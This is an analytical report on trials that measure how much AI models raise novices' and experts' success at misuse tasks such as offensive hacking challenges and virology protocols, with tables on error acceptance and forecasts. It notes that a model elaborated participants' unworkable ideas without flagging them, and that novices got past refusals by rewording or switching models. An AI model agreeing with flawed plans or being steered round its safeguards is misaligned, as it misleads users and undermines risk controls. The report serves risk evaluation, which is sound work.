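Ratios also shrink near the top because there are only 36 challenges. If a human team solves 20, an AI team can solve at most 1.8 times as many. A smaller ratio can also correspond to a larger gain in challenges solved. If an ordinary human team solved two challenges and a top one solved 15, the reported ratios would mean that the ordinary AI team solved about four more than its human counterpart and the top AI team about ten more.

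Newer AI agents may make some of these comparisons obsolete. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run its own programs (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

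A chatbot user has to decide whether to follow each suggestion. An agent can try a command and, if it fails, try another, so the user has fewer wrong suggestions to accept, and expertise may matter much less. But Sperisen and colleagues operated the agent themselves, and no novices took part. The target systems also had no active defenders, who might respond to a mistake before the agent could correct it.

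### PhD-level biologists and the errors they left in

Anthropic's trials provide better evidence about errors because the graders counted serious ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that it asked PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

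| Who produced the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, so access to the model helped trained people. But even the best protocol had two critical failures.

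The last two rows bear most directly on reliance. The protocols that trained biologists wrote with the model's help had about as many critical failures as those the model wrote alone, which suggests that the biologists were not good at catching its mistakes. The model's solo protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols.

This doesn't prove that the biologists accepted the model's errors. They may have fixed some and added others, or left out steps that the model was never asked about. The model working alone also had access to more tools, and there were only five attempts. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a PhD in biology is enough to filter out a model's errors on a specialised task.

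Comparisons between the models are less reliable. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four to fit in the 16 hours. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

In a second trial, ten biologists of the same kind used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Graders didn't consider any plan both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps that specialists noticed.

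The graders found that some errors began with a participant's unworkable idea, which the model developed without pointing out that it wouldn't work. Wrong output of this kind is especially hard to reject because it agrees with what the person already thinks. The quiz teams had the same difficulty when an AI system repeated their wrong answer.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work through scenarios with the model. They did better than the ten biologists, and most reached a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps. This doesn't establish that specialists make better use of AI, because they rated their own plans, while independent graders assessed the biologists' plans. Anthropic also assumes that specialists could find workable plans without AI, so their success doesn't show how much the model contributed.

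Unlike OpenAI's students, participants in all these Anthropic exercises used a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, so refusals can't explain the biologists' mistakes.

### Experts outside their speciality

Several of Anthropic's specialists independently noticed that the model seemed to help most in the areas they knew least about. One suggested this was because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. For example, an immunologist may notice many small mistakes in a model's immunology advice but think its equally flawed chemistry advice is excellent.

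If this is common, a questionnaire that asks people how much AI helped them will overstate how useful it is to novices. It also means a trial can't treat "biologist" as a single level of expertise. A PhD in plant genetics teaches someone how experiments fail and what a sound protocol looks like, but not necessarily how a particular virus behaves.

Kevin Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) describes a trial in which biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, a subject they had not studied before. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Participants with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, though the difference was not statistically significant.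 The model's false statements misled some of those who used it.

A specialist in the subject might have rejected those statements, but Esvelt compared biologists with and without AI, so we can't tell from his results how much better a specialist would have done. His results do show that general scientific training doesn't reliably protect people from a plausible falsehood about an unfamiliar subject. The same is probably true of attackers, who may have a relevant degree but still need help with the parts of a project they don't understand.

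### The same reliance can produce opposite results

Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can depend on how a trial scores success. In the invented example below, a novice and an expert each accept 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right 80% of the time. The only difference is that, without AI, the novice gets 30% of steps right and the expert gets 80%. The lower rows show how often each would complete a task that requires ten correct steps in a row, if success on one step doesn't affect the next.

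| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one step | 30% | 72% | 42 points |
| Expert, one step | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Novice, all ten steps | Almost 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| Expert, all ten steps | 11% | 23% | 12 points |

The novice gains seven times as much as the expert on a single step, but only a third as much on the full task, because the novice still gets too many steps wrong to finish. Neither person's ability to judge the model's output has changed.

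The hacking results resemble the upper rows, since the novices gained most on the opening questions. OpenAI's scoring was closer to the lower rows because someone who made an early mistake could lose credit for later steps. Scoring may not have caused the difference between the two trials, which also used different models in different fields, but because it could have, we can't infer better judgment from a larger gain.

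Task difficulty also affects how much each group can gain from using a model. Experts have little to gain on a task they can already do, while novices may be unable to complete one that requires a long series of correct decisions, even with a very good model. A fair comparison would need tasks of several difficulties, so that neither group scores close to 0% or 100% on all of them.

Labels for skill levels also differ across trials. OpenAI's "students" had taken at least one university biology course. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, set a similar minimum for the biology part of their trial but called the participants non-experts. Someone with a biology course and some coding experience could therefore count as a student in one trial and a non-expert in another, and might fall into either tier of a hacking trial.

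That Amazon trial, which had no expert participants, also found that good instructions don't guarantee better plans. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four CBRN fields, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological one. The lack of a confirmed improvement in the other three could be because people relied too little on the model, accepted its errors, or already made good plans without AI.

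### Scores without acceptance rates

OpenAI and Anthropic report the quality of the finished work, but not how often people at each skill level accepted correct and wrong output. RAND's main results are completion rates and times, which can't be used to work out those acceptance rates. We therefore can't tell from these results whether experts are better than novices at rejecting wrong advice on misuse tasks.

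Conversation records could help fill this gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. However, that trial had no experts to compare with the novices. OpenAI saved its participants' questions to GPT-4. If it also kept the answers, specialists could check which advice each group followed, although the different versions of GPT-4 would still complicate the comparison.

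The Amazon trial's design would suit this purpose well. One group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, and specialists scored the accuracy of each part of both versions. Comparing the two versions would show where participants corrected mistakes and where they replaced correct material with errors. This is the same idea as asking for a first answer before showing the advice, applied to a long piece of work.

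To compare novices with experts, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks and the same model, one that does not refuse requests. They would also need another group that revises its plans without AI, because people often improve their work on a second look. Gupta and colleagues did not bring their internet-only group back for the second day, so any improvement between the two versions could have come partly from the extra time.

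## What reliance does to estimates of novice uplift

Evaluators often have a model's score on a written test but no trial of novices using the model. A common inference is that the score must overstate how much the model would help novices, because they can't spot its errors. Hong and colleagues give a version of this argument as one explanation for the gap between models' benchmark scores and their own laboratory results. They add that benchmark questions come from experts and use technical language, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices.

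The conclusion held on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, one of the written tests that Zhang and colleagues used. The best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to AI scored 25.3%. If those novices would have scored about 5% without AI, it raised their scores by about 20 percentage points, less than half the 44 points suggested by the model's score.

Novices' failure to spot the model's errors doesn't explain why they scored below it, though, because copying every answer would have given them the same score as the model. A novice can score below the model only by missing some questions that it gets right.

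Model-alone scores don't always overstate what novices can do with AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI did about as well as the average model. On the long virology coding task, Zhang's team counted every refusal as a zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. A novice who gets a refusal can reword the request or switch to another model. Only about 10% of participants with AI described any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

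### One question at a time

The formula for assisted accuracy shows how much overreliance could have lowered scores on the molecular biology test. It uses the model's score (p = 0.492) and accuracy without AI (b). For novices, b is assumed to be 0.05, which matches both their adjusted average without AI and their score on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts scored 32.5% without AI, so their b is 0.325.

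| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Most that accepting wrong output could cost | 2.5 points | 16.5 points |
| Gain from accepting 10 more of every 100 correct outputs | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Gain from rejecting 10 more of every 100 wrong outputs | 0.25 points | 1.7 points |

Even if the novices had accepted every wrong answer from the model, learning to reject them all would have added only about 2.5 points, because they would usually have given a wrong answer of their own instead. Their actual score of 25.3% implies that they ended up with between 43% and 49% of the correct answers the best model could have given them. Accepting every correct answer it could have given would have added about 24 to 26 points.

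A one-point rise in h, the acceptance rate for correct output, therefore raises the novice's score about 18 times as much as a one-point fall in f, the acceptance rate for wrong output. For the expert, the ratio is about 2. This ratio equals the model's odds of being right divided by the person's odds of being right alone. If more time per question had raised the experts' unaided score to 50%, the two changes would have helped them about equally.

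The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 5%. At 10%, overreliance could lower a novice's score by 5 points, and the ratio would be about 9 instead of 18. Also, a novice who would get five questions in 100 right alone can lose at most those five correct answers, whichever questions the model gets wrong. Overreliance could lower scores more on an easier test. If a novice could guess correctly a quarter of the time and the model scored 60%, accepting wrong answers could lower the novice's score by up to 10 points.

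Not everyone used the best model, however. Across all the task sets, participants sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to several other models. If the models that novices used would have scored 40% on the molecular biology test, accepting every correct answer would still have added 15 to 18 points, compared with at most 3 from rejecting every wrong one.

The answers also came from conversations, so the calculation can't separate correct answers that novices rejected from those they never received. Both happened in the British study of medical chatbots. Scoring may also account for some of the losses, because the test gave no partial credit. A novice who copied a correct answer but changed one item scored zero. Participants with AI came closer to the right set of statements than those without it, and some of their apparent rejections may have been nearly correct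 answers.

A more serious objection is that novices who rejected an answer could ask another model instead of relying on their own knowledge. If a second model were right on 30% of the questions that the first got wrong, rejecting every wrong answer could add as many as 15 points instead of 2.5. Some novices may also have accepted a weak model's wrong answer to a question that the best model would have got right. That form of overreliance would help explain the shortfall.

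To gain the full 15 points, though, a novice would have to recognise every wrong answer without rejecting any correct ones, and models often make the same mistakes. Novices could also have avoided the errors of weaker models by copying the best model every time. They would then have scored about 49% without learning any biology or judging answers better. Better judgment might have raised their score further.

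### Tasks with many steps

Errors matter much more when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gives the right instruction for 90% of them, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. A novice who follows every instruction succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. A user who catches and repairs 70% of the errors gets 97% of the steps right and succeeds 74% of the time. Repairing those errors raises the success rate by 7 percentage points on a single step and by 39 on the whole task.

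A user who notices an error also has to know how to fix it. Someone who catches 90% of the errors but can repair only a third of those would finish 48% of the time. This is another reason to expect experts to do better on long tasks, even if a cautious novice is just as suspicious of the model.

Real tasks don't follow this calculation exactly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each. Multiplying the success rates gives about 1% for participants without AI and 2% for those with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

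One reason is that participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the success rate for virus production already reflects that requirement. Leaving the cell task out of the multiplication raises the predictions only to about 2% and 3%. The rest of the difference could be chance, since only nine people completed all three tasks, but the same capable people probably succeeded at several tasks.

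Multiplying average success rates across steps may underestimate how many novices could finish a task, because some novices are more accurate than others. If half of a group gets 97% of steps right and the other half 83%, the average is 90%. Multiplying that average over ten steps gives a completion rate of 35%, but 45% of the group would finish. This makes the exact estimates less reliable, but catching errors still matters because it is one way for a novice to join the more successful half.

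### When failure is easy to see

A novice who can't recognise wrong instructions, and so accepts all of them, may still notice when one doesn't work. How much time the novice wastes depends on how soon the failure shows. If each failed step is obvious at once and the next try is independent of the last, the ten-step task takes an average of about 11 step attempts. If failure shows only at the end and the novice has to start again, it takes the equivalent of about 29.

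Retries can make up for a lack of judgment in the same way. A novice who never catches an error has a 35% chance of finishing the task on one attempt but a 72% chance of finishing at least once in three. The user who repairs 70% of the errors has a 74% chance on a single attempt. But retries help only if something changes between them. If the model keeps giving the same wrong instruction and the novice keeps following it, every attempt will fail.

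Hong and colleagues gave participants many chances to learn from failure. Participants with AI needed a median of three attempts to grow cells successfully, compared with four for those without it, and five attempts to measure liquids successfully, compared with eight. On the DNA task, participants could send samples for sequencing daily and get results within 24 hours.

Sequencing could show that the DNA was wrong, but only to people who had got far enough to have DNA to sequence. People in both groups took a median of two attempts to succeed at this task. A clear sign of failure can let people notice an error without expertise, but they may still need expertise to fix it.

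Someone trying to misuse biology might have more than eight weeks, so the trial could understate what retries can achieve. But they might lack the equipment, materials and sequencing service that the researchers provided, so each failed attempt would take longer and cost more. Extra time would also help people without AI. If nearly everyone succeeded eventually, AI would hardly affect the final success rate, even if it saved months of work.

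### Why forecasters expected more uplift

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The table also includes the rates Hong's team assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

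| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated how often people would succeed, both with AI and without it. They may have overlooked how often novices would accept wrong output, but that can't explain their error about people who had no AI. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so their difference from the other forecasters could be due to chance.

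Forecasters' error about how many novices would succeed without AI explains only part of the gap between their forecasts and the results. Their overall forecasts imply that AI would make novices 2.25 times as likely to succeed. If they had known that 6.6% would succeed without AI and kept that ratio, they would have predicted that about 15% would succeed with AI, or 11 or 12 people, but only four did.

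This still doesn't show that novices accepted too many errors. The forecast success rates of 27% and 40% with AI were clearly too high, but the trial doesn't rule out the forecast of how much AI would multiply the success rate. After combining evidence from all the tasks, Active Site estimates that AI made novices between 0.69 and 2.4 times as likely to complete the three core tasks.

For the individual tasks, Hong's team assumed AI would add 27 percentage points to the success rate for assembling DNA and 5 points to the rate for growing cells. In the trial, it added about 14 points for growing cells, and the AI group did 3 points worse at assembling DNA. This pattern is consistent with hidden errors in the models' DNA sequences reducing uplift, but the models may have been less useful for the DNA task even to someone who could spot their mistakes.

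### Using experts as stand-ins for novices

A trial with experts can overstate or understate how much a model would help novices. If the expert in the earlier ten-step task repairs 70% of the model's errors and the novice repairs none, then with AI the expert finishes 74% of the time and the novice 35%. The model and the way people use it are the same in both rows below.

| Expert's success without AI | Expert's uplift | Novice's uplift, starting from almost 0% |
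|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 74 points | 35 points |
| 70% | 4 points | 35 points |

In the first row, the expert trial overstates novice uplift because the expert can repair errors that the novice would miss. This could happen on an unfamiliar project that still draws on the expert's general training. In the second row, the trial understates novice uplift because the expert needs little help. An evaluator therefore has to know how well experts would do without AI before using their uplift to estimate that of novices.

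Sometimes the two errors cancel out. If experts took the molecular biology test with the best model and accepted 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they would gain about 20 points. Novices who accepted answers at the same rates would gain 36 points because they had more to learn from the model. The novices in the actual trial also gained about 20 points, because they obtained or used fewer of the correct answers. An expert trial would therefore have estimated novice uplift correctly by coincidence, and the match might disappear with a different test or a better interface.

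Evaluators could instead use experts to set an upper limit. If experts with a model can't complete a task, novices with the same model probably can't either. This argument is about absolute success, so it doesn't require the two groups to have the same uplift. It can fail on short questions if the model is better than the experts and they keep overruling it. In the personal finance experiment, people who merely considered themselves experts finished behind everyone else for this reason. On long laboratory tasks, experts' practical skill and ability to repair errors make the upper limit more believable.

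However, a limit is less useful when experts succeed. Their success could mean the model made the task easy for everyone, or that it supplied the one piece the experts were missing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a trial with novices.

### Uplift and absolute success

Uplift can be very large even when success remains very unlikely. Suppose a project required correct answers to ten questions like those on the molecular biology test, with no feedback and no second attempts. If we multiply the novices' accuracy across all ten questions, AI would increase their chance of success by a factor of about ten million, but only to about one in a million.

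A small ratio can also accompany a large absolute increase. If AI raised a success rate from 50% to 60%, the ratio would be only 1.2, but ten more people in every 100 would succeed. Evaluators should therefore report the success rates with and without AI, as well as the difference or ratio between them.

Uplift is worth reporting because it measures the harm a model adds, which is arguably all that someone deciding whether to release the model should care about. But a ratio alone isn't enough to work out how many extra people would succeed. Governments planning defences also need to know how many people could succeed in total, including those who don't need AI.

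Forecasters seem to treat uplift and risk as related but not proportional. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk. An attacker would also need a motive, materials and a way to cause harm, none of which the trial would measure.

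After learning the real results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These judgments suggest that most forecasters did not take low uplift in one trial as proof of safety.

### As models become more accurate

Overreliance lowers novices' accuracy less when the AI makes fewer errors. On single questions, it can lower accuracy by at most (1 − p)b, where p is the model's accuracy and b is the novice's accuracy without AI. For a novice who is right 5% of the time without AI, this limit falls from 2.5 percentage points with the best model on the molecular biology test to 0.25 points with a model that scores 95%.

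Failing to use correct output, by contrast, loses novices more correct answers as models improve. If novices still got only 49% of the model's correct answers, they would score about 49% with a model that scored 95%. The gap between them and the model would grow from 24 points to 46. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect underreliance to become more common and more harmful as models overtake people on more tasks. Novices may accept more answers as models improve, and better models may ask for information that users leave out. But an evaluator who assumes the whole gap comes from accepting errors would wrongly expect it to close on its own.

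The effect of better models is more complicated on tasks with many steps. The table shows how often people finish the ten-step task when they fix none of the model's errors and when they fix 70% of them.

| Model right on each step | No errors repaired | 70% of errors repaired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 28% | 27 points |
| 80% | 11% | 54% | 43 points |
| 90% | 35% | 74% | 39 points |
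| 95% | 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| 99% | 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The ability to catch errors matters most when the model is good but not excellent, because a poor model makes more mistakes than even a careful user can repair and an excellent one makes few. Improving accuracy from 60% to 80% would therefore widen the gap between people who can repair errors and people who can't, while improving it from 90% to 99% would nearly close the gap.

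People may attempt longer tasks as models improve, which would restore the gap between users who repair the model's errors and users who don't. If a model is right on 99% of steps, someone who repairs no errors would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who repairs 70% of them. These figures are almost the same as for a ten-step task at 90% accuracy. But a particular laboratory procedure doesn't get longer when the model improves, so the correction for overreliance should still shrink for that procedure.

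The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Even if users could repair only 20% of them instead of 70%, they would finish the ten-step task with the 99% model 92% of the time instead of 97%. A rare error could still matter a great deal if it were dangerous and didn't just make the task fail.

Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected slow progress in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since AI has often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. But novices must also carry out the instructions correctly. Even with a perfect model, a novice who did each of ten steps properly 90% of the time, with no retries, would finish only 35% of the time.
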